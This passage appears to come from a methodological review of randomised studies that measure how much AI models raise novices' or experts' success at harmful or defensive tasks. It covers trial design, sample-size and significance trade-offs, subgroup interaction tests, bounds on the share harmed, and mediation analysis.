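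Keeping the model version fixed also has a drawback, because an attacker would switch to a better model as soon as one appeared. The researchers in the biology trial added new models on days 28 and 35, so they estimated the effect of access to the best models of that summer. With either approach, the result is soon out of date. Five months after the RAND cyber trial ended, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, judged that AI as of April 2026 made such attacks much more widely available than the models of 2025 did.

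### Training, tasks and scoring

Uplift depends on skill with AI, so a trial without training can underestimate what practised users would achieve. Everyone in the biology trial took a four-hour course on language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. Because both groups took it, the course could not explain a difference between them. The course may have been too short, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, even though much laboratory work depends on what things look like.

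The tasks can resemble only part of the harmful activity, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others. The biology trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants carried out separate steps instead of one continuous project. Its result therefore doesn't show whether a novice could complete the whole project alone.

The difficulty of a task matters as much as its realism. If 98% of the control group succeed, AI can add at most 2 percentage points, and if the task is too hard for everyone, AI will appear to add nothing. Kelly and colleagues recommend a pilot study to check for this. But a pilot can mislead, as the biology researchers found when novices had a much easier time growing cells than expected and a much harder time with other tasks. If hardly anyone succeeds, researchers can still learn something by recording how far each person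 got, as well as whether they finished.

Scoring should test whether the work achieves its purpose. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), participants repaired flaws in programs, some with a language model and some by hand. They could run one set of tests as often as they liked, but the researchers ran a second, hidden set on the final version to catch repairs that only appeared to work. Without the hidden tests, a model that was good at passing the visible ones would have seemed more useful for defense than it was. Attack plans pose the same problem, because a grader may find a plan convincing even though it would fail.

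### Blinding and contamination

Participants inevitably know whether they have an AI system. Those who do may try harder because they expect it to work, and those who don't may become discouraged. Paskov and colleagues point out that whether this distorts the result depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to isolate the model's capability has to remove the effect of expectations, but a study of realistic use can include it because real users have expectations too.

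It is easier to hide group assignments from graders than from participants. In the biology trial, two coordinators who did no grading collected both groups' samples and shuffled them before anyone assessed them. Written answers are harder to disguise because a grader may recognise an AI system's style. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying information, shuffling the answers and measuring how well independent graders agree.

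Contamination occurs when people in the control group use AI anyway. One practitioner expected this to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, and a fifth of the control group use it and get the full benefit. The control group's rate becomes 6%, so the measured effect shrinks from 5 points to 4. To detect the smaller difference with the same reliability, the researchers would need about 720 people per group instead of 430.

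The biology researchers gave participants study laptops and phones and put the two groups in separate rooms. Other practitioners suggested an amnesty after the study, so that people who had cheated could admit it without penalty and the researchers could exclude their data. But excluding these people could leave the groups mismatched, because those who cheat may be those who found the task hardest. Long studies under realistic conditions are the most exposed to contamination. Prizes for success give participants something like an attacker's motivation, but can also make contamination worse by giving them a reason to cheat.

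### Parallel groups, crossovers and staggered roll-outs

In a parallel-group trial, each person works either with AI or without it. This design is simple and is the only practical one for tasks that take many weeks, but differences between people can obscure AI's effect. Suppose four security experts would score 20, 40, 60 and 80 without AI, and AI adds 5 points to each score. If the two weakest experts are randomly assigned AI, it will appear to lower scores by an average of 35 points. If the two strongest are assigned it, it will appear to raise them by 45.

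In a crossover design, each person works both with and without AI, so researchers can compare each expert's two scores and find the 5-point gain every time. But real scores also vary from one occasion to the next, so the crossover's advantage depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions. If scores are equally spread out in both conditions, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a parallel-group trial for the same precision. With ρ = 0.8, 20 people can replace 200. Crossovers are therefore attractive for studies of experts, who are scarce and differ widely.

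When the same people work with and without AI, the order of the conditions has to vary. In one part of a study described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people judged eight health claims, always with AI for the first four and without it for the last four. In one group, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2%. Losing the AI system may have caused the drop, but practice, tiredness or a lingering effect of the assisted trials could also have contributed, and no analysis of those eight judgements can separate these causes. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a better design, which used four sequences for two programming tasks so that each task came first as often as second, and appeared with AI as often as without.

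Carryover occurs when the first condition affects performance in the second, and varying the order does not remove it. Suppose AI adds 10 points, but people who start with it learn enough to score 4 points higher afterwards without it. The difference is 10 for those who start without AI and 6 for those who start with it, so the study reports an average of 8. A break between sessions can help if the problem is tiredness. The plan in *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025) allows 15 minutes between programming tasks. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used a 28-day break and detected no carryover. However, 17 of the 68 participants did not return for the second session, and a test on those who remained could have missed a moderate amount of carryover.

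A break between conditions, however long, doesn't make people forget a skill. This is a serious objection to using crossovers in misuse studies, because the knowledge a user keeps is part of the harm the study is meant to measure. Researchers sometimes combine crossovers with designs in which each person works in only one condition. In the novice biology study that used Google's "Web" tab, ten people without a scientific or technical background alternated between conditions, while 47 with such a background each worked in only one.

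In a staggered roll-out, a company releases a product to some customers before others, and researchers compare those who have access with those still waiting over the same period. One practitioner thought this an underused opportunity because companies often release in phases anyway. The design also measures what happens in ordinary use, with far more people than a laboratory can hold. But the order of access has to be random or depend on something unrelated to the outcome, such as server capacity. If the organisations that attackers target most get access first, the comparison will be as misleading as the one in Simpson's paradox.

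Roll-outs are probably better for studying defenders than attackers. A company can compare break-ins at customers with and without a security tool, but it can't measure misuse by comparing regions with and without access. An attacker in a region with access may strike a victim in a region that doesn't have it yet, and the harm would then be counted in the wrong group.

### How many people a study needs

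The required sample depends on the size of the effect and on how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. The significance level is the probability of declaring an effect when there is none. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size when it exists. For a comparison of two success rates, p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, the approximate number of people per group is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

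where a is 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 2.81 for 0.5%, and b is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.64 for 95%.

Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and researchers want to detect a rise to 10%. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people. At a 0.5% significance level, each group needs about 730. The table also covers a rise to 25% and a power of 95%.

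| People needed per group | Rise from 5% to 10% | Rise from 5% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, 80% power | 430 | 46 |
| 0.5% level, 80% power | 730 | 78 |
| 5% level, 95% power | 715 | 76 |
| 0.5% level, 95% power | 1,090 | 116 |

A study's chance of detecting an effect depends far more on the size of the effect than on the strictness of the test. A study with 110 participants, the median in the interviews, has 55 per group. It can reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 23%, but has only about a one in six chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%. If the seven studies of worst-case misuse were of typical size, they were probably not sensitive to small effects. Comparing effects between subgroups requires roughly four times as many participants, according to Kelly and colleagues.

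These calculations also depend on a guess about the control group's success rate. The biology trial was planned on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Far fewer people succeeded. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

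### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by recording a dated plan before they see the results. Otherwise they could test ten outcomes and report only the one that AI appeared to improve, or leave out the one that looked alarming. Kelly and colleagues recommend naming a single primary outcome in advance and reporting every departure from the plan.

A study can still be sound if the researchers depart from their plan. After the biology trial ended, the researchers lowered the standard for success in one task to a fifth of the original, but they did this before they knew which participants had had AI, so they could not have chosen the new standard to favour either group. Outsiders should also be able to inspect the plan. The health-claims team wrote a protocol in advance but did not register it externally, so readers have to trust the team's account of it. Vaccaro and colleagues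 propose that when publishing a plan would be dangerous, national AI safety institutes keep it in a restricted registry and review the method beforehand.

Many published results lack basic information. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, three had at most ten people or teams in each condition, and only one shared its data.

### False alarms and missed dangers

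The decision rule states which results will lead to which action, and researchers should settle it before the trial begins. Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, instead of the customary 0.05, because early studies set precedents, researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and deployment decisions depend on the findings. They allow a less strict level for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

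Vaccaro and colleagues argue for the opposite priority because, in safety work, failing to notice that a model makes a catastrophe possible is worse than a false alarm. They recommend a significance level of 0.05 with at least 95% power. They also recommend that researchers use corrections for testing several hypotheses sparingly, since these make each test stricter and can hide a real risk.

Suppose regulators test 1,000 models with 430 people per group. A hundred of the models double novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, and the other 900 have no effect.

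| Significance level | Dangerous models detected | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models that appear dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 20 | about 23 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | about 2 |

At the 5% level, only 2.5% of the harmless models appear dangerous, because chance produces apparent reductions in success as often as increases. The stricter level prevents about 20 false alarms but misses 30 more dangerous models, so it is the worse choice if missing a dangerous model is more than about two-thirds as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the stricter level would prevent about 22 false alarms and miss 3 more dangerous models. The looser level would then be better only if a miss were more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, which is surely true when the danger is a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Vaccaro and colleagues' objection therefore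 holds for studies of severe harm when the number of participants is fixed.

With enough participants, the conflict between limiting false positives and limiting missed effects almost disappears. In the sample-size table, 80% power at the 0.5% level takes about 730 people per group, and 95% power at the 5% level takes about 715. Achieving 95% power at the 0.5% level takes about 1,090 per group, but only three of the 16 studies in the interviews had even 1,000 participants in total. The more important choice is the smallest effect worth detecting. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a fivefold increase, which in the table is a rise from 5% to 25% and takes only 76 people per group. A study of that size would usually miss a doubling, and deciding whether a doubling is tolerable requires a judgement about the harm as well as statistics.

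Kelly and colleagues also advise against treating 0.005 as a strict cutoff. They want researchers to report the effect size with its uncertainty and to describe weaker evidence as suggestive. A developer could reasonably act on suggestive evidence of a catastrophic risk. To avoid mistaking a result that misses the threshold for proof of safety, both groups recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit chosen in advance. If a model has no effect on a 5% success rate, researchers would need about 325 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that any change is smaller than 5 percentage points in either direction. The health-claims study also set limits of 5 points, and its equivalence test was inconclusive even though 474 participants had returned for the follow-up.

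The argument for a lenient significance level applies to evidence of harm. When a developer cites a study of defenders to justify a release, the more serious mistake is a false finding of benefit, so Kelly and colleagues' stricter level protects better against it.

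## How can a subgroup effect be told apart from noise?

Studies estimate subgroup effects less precisely than the average effect, because each subgroup contains only some of the participants. Suppose a trial gives an AI system to half its novices and half its experts, and scores everyone's work out of 100. The estimated average gain from AI is 8.4 points for novices and 3.9 for experts. Each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, so chance typically moves it about that far from the true effect.

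The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if AI had no effect. It is 0.005 for novices and 0.19 for experts, so the researchers could truthfully write that AI produced a significant gain in novices but not in experts. Many readers would conclude that AI helps novices more.

The trial hardly supports that conclusion. An interaction test compares the two effects with each other instead of comparing each with zero. The difference is 8.4 − 3.9 = 4.5 points. Both estimates are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points. The difference is therefore 1.1 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.29. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.8 to 12.8 points, so experts may gain more than novices. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (Gelman, 2019) uses nearly the same figures to show that two runs of an identical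 experiment can easily produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2.

The mistake is easier to see when the subgroups are absurd. In *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group (EBCTCG) imagines a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm. Among patients born on even dates, 18 of 500 die with treatment and 22 of 500 without it, a difference that is not significant. Among those born on odd dates, 22 of 500 die with treatment and 38 of 500 without it, a significant difference. Nobody would conclude that the treatment works only for people born on odd dates. The EBCTCG estimates that a contrast at least this extreme would arise by chance about one time in eight.

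*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, therefore recommends an interaction test and asks researchers to report the difference in effect between subgroups with a confidence interval. The guide cites a survey of 50 trial reports in which 35 analysed subgroups, but only 42% of those used interaction tests.

When the outcome is success or failure, the result of an interaction test can depend on how researchers measure the effect. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 10% among novices and from 40% to 50% among experts. Experts gain more in percentage points (10 against 5), but novices gain more as a ratio (2 against 1.25). *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* recommends choosing, before the analysis, the measure on which the effect is most likely to be similar across subgroups. But if a treatment raises the success rate in one subgroup and lowers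 it in another, the effects are opposite on every measure.

### How many people an interaction test needs

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the cost of an interaction test. Suppose N people take part, half of them novices and half experts, and half of each group have AI. Individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people, so its standard error is

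√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the effect in novices minus the effect in experts. It involves four means, each from N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many.

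The table applies these formulas to an average gain of 4 points, with σ = 20. Detecting this average gain takes about 780 people in total at a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Gain for novices | Gain for experts | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | about 12,500 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | about 3,100 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | about 780 |
| 12 | −4 | 16 | about 200 |

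*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern, with the required sample size rising from 664 to 2,656 and then to 10,624 as the interaction halves and halves again. The fourfold increase in sample size that Kelly and colleagues recommend for subgroup comparisons is therefore enough only if the difference between subgroups is at least as large as the average effect.

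Subgroup differences are easiest to detect when the effects are opposite. If AI raises novices' scores by 5 points and lowers experts' by 5, the average effect is zero, so even a very large trial can't detect one. But about 500 people are enough to detect the 10-point difference between the groups, the same number needed to detect an average effect of 5. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that one group benefits and the other is harmed, even if it would be too small to compare two groups that both benefit a little. Gelman says that when an effect is large in one group and absent in the other, he would probably report the two effects separately and take little interest in their average.

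Most uplift studies are still too small to detect any but very large differences between subgroup effects. The median study size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews was 110 participants. With that sample and the same σ of 20, a study has 80% power only if the effects in two subgroups differ by at least about 21 points, such as a gain of 10.5 in one group and an equal loss in the other.

Unequal subgroups require even more participants. If one subgroup is a share s of the participants, the required total is 1/(4s(1 − s)) times the total for equal subgroups. This factor is 2.8 when s is 10%, and about 25 when s is 1%, the share of malicious users in the invented country with 1,000 intrusions. Researchers can avoid this increase by recruiting equal numbers from each group, then calculating the population average with the averaging formula and the groups' real shares.

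An interaction test with low power is misleading whether or not it finds a difference. Gelman considers a study that has 80% power to detect the average effect, where the true interaction is half as large as that effect. The study has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and when it does, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. A test that finds no difference may give what *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* calls a "false sense of consistency". A small study that finds no significant difference between novices and experts is therefore poor evidence that AI affects them equally.

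### The danger of searching

A well-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 9.4% of patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those given a placebo. Aspirin reduced the odds of vascular death by 23% (p < 0.00001).

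The researchers then divided the patients by star sign. Among those born under Gemini or Libra, 150 patients on aspirin and 147 on the placebo died. Aspirin appeared to raise their odds of death by 9%, with a standard error of 13 points. Among everyone else, it reduced the odds by 28%, with a standard error of 5 points.

An interaction test does not remove this absurd result. The two effects differ by 37 points, with a standard error of √(13² + 5²), or about 14, so the p-value is about 0.008. But nobody had a reason to single out Gemini and Libra before seeing the data, and twelve star signs make 66 pairs. Even if aspirin worked equally well for every sign, we would expect about one pair with a contrast this strong in every two such trials.

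Results by star sign were also unstable in an earlier trial, ISIS-1, which tested the heart drug atenolol. According to the EBCTCG, the drug appeared to reduce deaths in the first two days by 71% among people born under Leo, compared with 30% overall. When the researchers instead counted deaths over the first week, only people born under Scorpio showed a significant benefit.

Medical subgroups can mislead in the same way, and they are harder to dismiss. In ISIS-2, aspirin also seemed not to prevent deaths in diabetics or in people who had already had a heart attack, and these differences were about as strong as the astrological one. The researchers found the result for people with a previous heart attack implausible because aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks in the same patients. A doctor who believed it might have withheld a treatment that saved about 25 lives per 1,000 patients.

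Researchers are most tempted to search for subgroup effects when a trial finds no average effect. Gelman calls interactions an "escape valve" for studies whose main hypothesis has failed, and mentions a claim that the size of men's arms affects their political attitudes, which depended on an interaction with their parents' social status. It is reasonable to suspect that a null average hides opposite effects, but a search through enough subgroups will nearly always appear to confirm it. If AI has no effect on anybody and a researcher tests 12 separate groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

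### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to name a few subgroups in advance and predict which will benefit more. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, written for reviewers who support an American panel on preventive medicine, includes both practices in a checklist for judging subgroup claims. It warns that no significance test is reliable for subgroups picked after researchers have seen the data. Naming the right subgroups in advance requires knowing which characteristics matter. If AI helps people who check its answers and harms those who don't, researchers who planned to compare only job titles will miss this.

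#### Stratified randomisation

Stratified randomisation, which assigns participants separately within each subgroup, keeps the arms balanced. If a trial includes 20 experts and assigns them by individual coin tosses, the split will be 13 to 7 or worse about a quarter of the time. Stratification guarantees 10 in each arm. It requires researchers to measure the characteristic that defines the subgroups accurately beforehand. If they misclassify a tenth of novices as experts and a tenth of experts as novices, the measured difference between the groups' effects will shrink by a fifth.

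Stratification doesn't make up for a small sample. *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, a plan for a trial of a hormone treatment for infertility, stratifies about 860 participants into two groups and states that this is enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between the groups' effects. By Gelman's formula, the trial would detect such a difference only about 30% of the time, even with groups of equal size. It could reliably detect a difference of about 19 points. The planners calculated the sample size needed to detect an average gain of 10 points, but detecting a difference of the same size between the groups' effects takes four times as many people.

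#### Correction for multiple tests

Researchers who test several subgroups can require stronger evidence from each. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 66 pairs of star signs, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0008, and the Gemini and Libra result is no longer significant. The correction limits the chance of even one false finding but makes real effects harder to detect.

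The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among significant results. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and multiply each by the number of tests divided by its rank. With three tests and p-values of 0.01, 0.24 and 0.52, the corrected values are 0.03, 0.36 and 0.52. The usual version assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Either correction works only if researchers count every comparison they tried, including unpublished ones.

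#### Partial pooling

Partial pooling moves each subgroup's estimate towards the overall result, and moves imprecise estimates furthest:

pooled estimate = w × subgroup estimate + (1 − w) × overall estimate, where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²).

SE is the standard error of the subgroup estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across subgroups. For Gemini and Libra, the subgroup estimate is a 9% increase in the odds of death, with a standard error of 13 points, and the overall estimate is a 23% reduction. If the true effects vary across star signs with a standard deviation of 5 points, w is 0.13 and the pooled estimate is a 19% reduction. If the true effects don't vary, the pooled estimate is a 23% reduction. The ISIS-2 researchers recommended this kind of reasoning, and argued that the overall result was the best guide to aspirin's effect on people of any star sign.

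Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect any particular subgroup to differ from the rest. This is true of star signs and perhaps of novices from different universities, but not of attackers and defenders, whose effects on intrusions we expect to have opposite signs. If a study contained many kinds of defenders and a few attackers, pooling them all would shift the estimate for attackers towards the defenders' benefit and could hide a real danger. Researchers should instead pool the different kinds of attackers separately from the different kinds of defenders. The same objection limits the ISIS-2 paper's broader advice to presume that a treatment works in the same direction in every subgroup. That advice was about patients whom doctors already considered suitable for aspirin.

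#### Causal forests with held-out data

A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches for subgroups automatically. It builds many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly divides participants by characteristics recorded before the trial, such as age or years of experience, to make the effects on the two sides as different as possible. Within each final group, the tree compares people with and without AI. Averaging over the trees gives a predicted effect for a person with any combination of characteristics.

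Using the same people to choose a tree's groups and estimate their effects would exaggerate the differences between groups, as the search through star signs did. Each tree therefore uses some participants to choose the groups and others to estimate the effects. Researchers can also hold out part of the data from the whole search. They then use the forest to sort the held-out people into those predicted to gain and those predicted to lose, and run a single interaction test on these two groups.

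Researchers can search part of their data for subgroup effects, then test what they find on the data they held out. This method can find subgroups that nobody predicted, but only if they depend on characteristics the researchers recorded. It also assumes that nobody looked at the held-out data during the search. Above all, it needs many participants. If a study of 110 people held out half of them, each of the four groups in the final test would contain about 14 people.

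### Opposite effects among Kenyan entrepreneurs

One AI trial found subgroup effects in opposite directions. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser on WhatsApp. It was built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. According to the study's online appendix, 322 owners received the adviser and 318 received links to ordinary business guides. The researchers surveyed revenue and profit three times before they introduced the adviser and four times afterwards, between May and November 2023.

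The researchers found that the adviser had no clear average effect on revenue and profit (p = 0.32). They then split the owners at the median of their performance before the trial. Owners in the weaker half did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The two effects differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

Otis and colleagues tested this difference, and the interaction had a p-value of 0.01. They also tested for differences by gender and previous use of ChatGPT, and found no clear evidence of either. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for these three comparisons, the p-value for past performance was 0.03. In a separate correction covering the main results, the loss among weaker owners had a p-value of 0.02 and the gain among stronger owners 0.09. There is therefore better evidence that the adviser harmed the weaker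 half than that it helped the stronger half. The earlier working paper put the loss at about 8% and stated the gain of just over 15% without the qualifier "may".

The researchers think the effects differed because stronger owners were better at choosing among the adviser's suggestions, which varied in quality. Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar answers. Among weaker owners, 41% of the control group reported discounts or advertising as changes to their business, and access to the adviser raised this share by 12 percentage points. Access produced no clear change among stronger owners. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised access to the adviser, not which suggestions owners followed.

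This is good but early evidence that an average near zero can hide opposite effects of AI. The interaction would not meet the 0.005 threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new causal claims, so by their standard it is only suggestive. The trial also followed owners for only a few months and tested a 2023 model. A more capable model might give bad advice less often, which would help the weaker owners most, or its bad advice might be more persuasive.

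The Kenyan trial's finding needs a replication in which researchers specify past performance in advance as the subgroup of interest. Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, study the related question of how founders' technical and managerial skills change AI's effect on digital businesses. Their study can't serve as that replication because they compare kinds of business before and after AI tools became widely available instead of assigning access at random.

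### What no trial can reveal

Even a very large trial with perfectly chosen subgroups usually can't show how many people a treatment harmed. Suppose half of all organisations suffer a break-in in a year, whether or not they have an AI tool. The tool may make no difference to any of them, or it may prevent every break-in that would otherwise have happened and cause one at every organisation that would otherwise have been safe. In the second case, it helps half of the organisations and harms the other half. The trial data would be the same in both cases, because each organisation is in only one arm.

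The data do limit the possibilities. Let p1 be the probability of a bad outcome with the treatment and p0 the probability without it. Everyone whom the treatment makes worse off has a bad outcome with it, so their share can't exceed p1. They would also have had a good outcome without it, so their share can't exceed 1 − p0. And p1 − p0 equals the share made worse off minus the share made better off, so the share made worse off must be at least p1 − p0. This gives

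max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ share made worse off ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning no method can narrow them without more information or assumptions. When p1 and p0 are both 50%, the bounds run from 0 to 50%.

Information about subgroups can narrow the bounds. Researchers calculate bounds within each subgroup and then average them, weighted by the subgroups' shares of the population. In the table, each invented population has two subgroups of equal size, and the overall risk of a break-in is 50% with or without the tool.

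| Population | Risk in subgroup A, without → with | Risk in subgroup B, without → with | Share made worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroups have the same risk | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% | 0 to 50% |
| Subgroups have different risks | 10% → 10% | 90% → 90% | 0 to 10% |
| Tool has opposite average effects | 30% → 50% | 70% → 50% | 10% to 40% |

In the second population, we can rule out widespread harm because we know who was at risk, even though the tool has no average effect in either subgroup. In the third, the subgroup effects are opposite, so the tool must have made at least 10% of organisations worse off. These ranges assume that we know the risks exactly and that one organisation's access doesn't affect another's outcome. In a real trial, we would also have to account for sampling error.

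The same limit applies when a developer gives each subgroup whatever works best for it on average. Kallus shows that the data can never rule out that such a policy gives everyone their best option, but usually can't confirm it either. The weaker Kenyan owners did nearly 10% worse on average, but some of them may have gained, and they would lose that benefit if the developer withdrew the adviser from the whole group.

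Misuse studies are an exception when nobody in a subgroup could complete the harmful task without AI. Then p0 is zero, both bounds equal p1, and the share of people whom AI enabled to succeed is exactly the success rate with AI. But seeing no successes in a control group doesn't prove that p0 is zero. If none of 50 people in the control group succeed, the true success rate without AI could still be as high as about 6%.

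## How can an effect be traced to the steps that produce it?

Suppose researchers randomly give half of a large group access to an AI system, then offer everyone the same optional task. Without AI, 40% start the task and 30% of those who start finish it, so 12% finish overall (0.4 × 0.3). With AI, 60% start but only 20% of those who start finish, which is also 12% overall (0.6 × 0.2). Access therefore has no average effect on finishing, although it seems to make people more likely to start and then worse at the work.

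Mediation analysis is a method for estimating these two contributions separately. Statisticians call the intermediate step, here starting the task, a mediator. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) examines how to separate effects that pass through a mediator from effects that bypass it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) extends the definitions of these effects to systems in which the steps interact.

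Let Y(a, m) be a person's outcome if their access is a (1 with AI, 0 without) and the mediator takes the value m. Let M(1) and M(0) be the values the mediator would take for that person with and without AI. Then, averaging over people:

- total effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the effect an ordinary trial measures
- indirect effect = average of Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the change if everyone worked without AI but started whenever AI would have led them to start
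- direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), the change if everyone worked with AI but only those who would have started without it did so

Pearl calls these direct and indirect effects "natural" because each person's mediator takes a value it would naturally have taken. A controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one value for everybody. If everyone had to start, and this didn't change the completion rate with or without AI, AI would lower the share who finish from 30% to 20%, a controlled direct effect of −10 points. The natural direct effect is −4 points, because only 40% of people would start without AI.

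### Two ways to split the same effect

The table shows the share of people who would finish under each combination of starting and completion rates.

| | 30% of starters finish, as without AI | 20% of starters finish, as with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% start, as without AI | 12% | 8% |
| 60% start, as with AI | 18% | 12% |

Access moves the group from the top left to the bottom right. If we change the starting rate first, the share who finish rises by 6 points and then falls by 6 when we change the completion rate. If we change the completion rate first, the share falls by 4 points and then rises by 4. Both splits are valid. They differ because the extra 20% of the group who start add 6 points if 30% of them finish, but 4 if 20% do. This difference of 2 points is the interaction between the two changes (20% × 10%).

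The indirect effect of +6 and the direct effect of −4 sum to +2, but the total effect is zero. The sum differs from the total because both effects are measured from the group without AI. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect of gaining access minus the direct effect of losing it, which here is 6 − 6 = 0. In a linear system, losing access exactly reverses the effect of gaining it, so the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total.

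When steps multiply, using ratios also avoids the problem. AI multiplies the starting rate by 1.5 and the completion rate by two-thirds, whichever rate we change first.

The more useful split depends on the decision. Suppose the task is harmful and the AI system is already public. A safeguard that stopped the system from affecting the work, but not from encouraging people to start, would raise the share who finish from 12% to 18%. Stopping the system from attracting extra people instead would lower it to 8%. Pearl gives a similar reason for wanting natural effects. A drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that plans to remove the headaches needs to know whether the drug would still work without the aspirin.

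### What the split assumes

The trial doesn't measure the 18% or the 8% in the table. To calculate the 18%, we have to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the people who start because of AI would finish at the same 30% rate as other starters if they worked without it.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 people start the work whether or not they have AI, and the same 12 of them finish either way. Another 20 start only because of AI, but they lack the skill to finish with or without it. The completion rate is 12/40 = 30% without AI and 12/60 = 20% with it, the same rates as before. AI makes nobody worse at the work, and the direct and indirect effects are both zero. The completion rate falls only because AI leads less skilled people to start.

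Here, skill affects both starting and finishing, and the researchers haven't measured it. Random assignment gives the two groups the same mix of skills, apart from chance, but people still decide whether to start, so the starters in one group can differ in skill from the starters in the other. Robins and Greenland showed that this difference can bias estimates of a direct effect made by adjusting for the intermediate step, which was then the most common method. Even a crossover trial can't separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions.

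Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) show in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that if a trial randomises only access, and the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, the possible range for the indirect effect always includes zero. The trial therefore can't show whether that effect is positive or negative. In the starting-and-finishing example, even if we assume that AI discourages nobody from starting, the indirect effect could be anywhere from 0 to +20 points, depending on how many of the 20 extra starters would have finished if they had started and worked without AI.

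To get a single figure, researchers usually need an assumption called sequential ignorability. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, state it in two parts. With A for access and X for characteristics measured before the trial, these are

{Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given X

Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The first part means that access is as good as random among people with the same measured characteristics. The second means that, among such people with the same access, the mediator is as good as random too. Random assignment guarantees only the first part. No trial can test the second, because it concerns outcomes that nobody observes.

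Imai, Keele and Yamamoto use the example of an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report made public order more important to students and appeared to reduce their tolerance of the Klan. But being conservative might have made students both care more about public order and tolerate the Klan more, whichever report they watched. The researchers therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

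### Pathways that data cannot separate

Measuring every common cause is still not enough if AI access changes one of them. Suppose access teaches people about the task, and this knowledge makes them more likely both to start and to finish once they have started. There are then four pathways from access to finishing:

1. access → finishing
2. access → starting → finishing
3. access → knowledge → finishing
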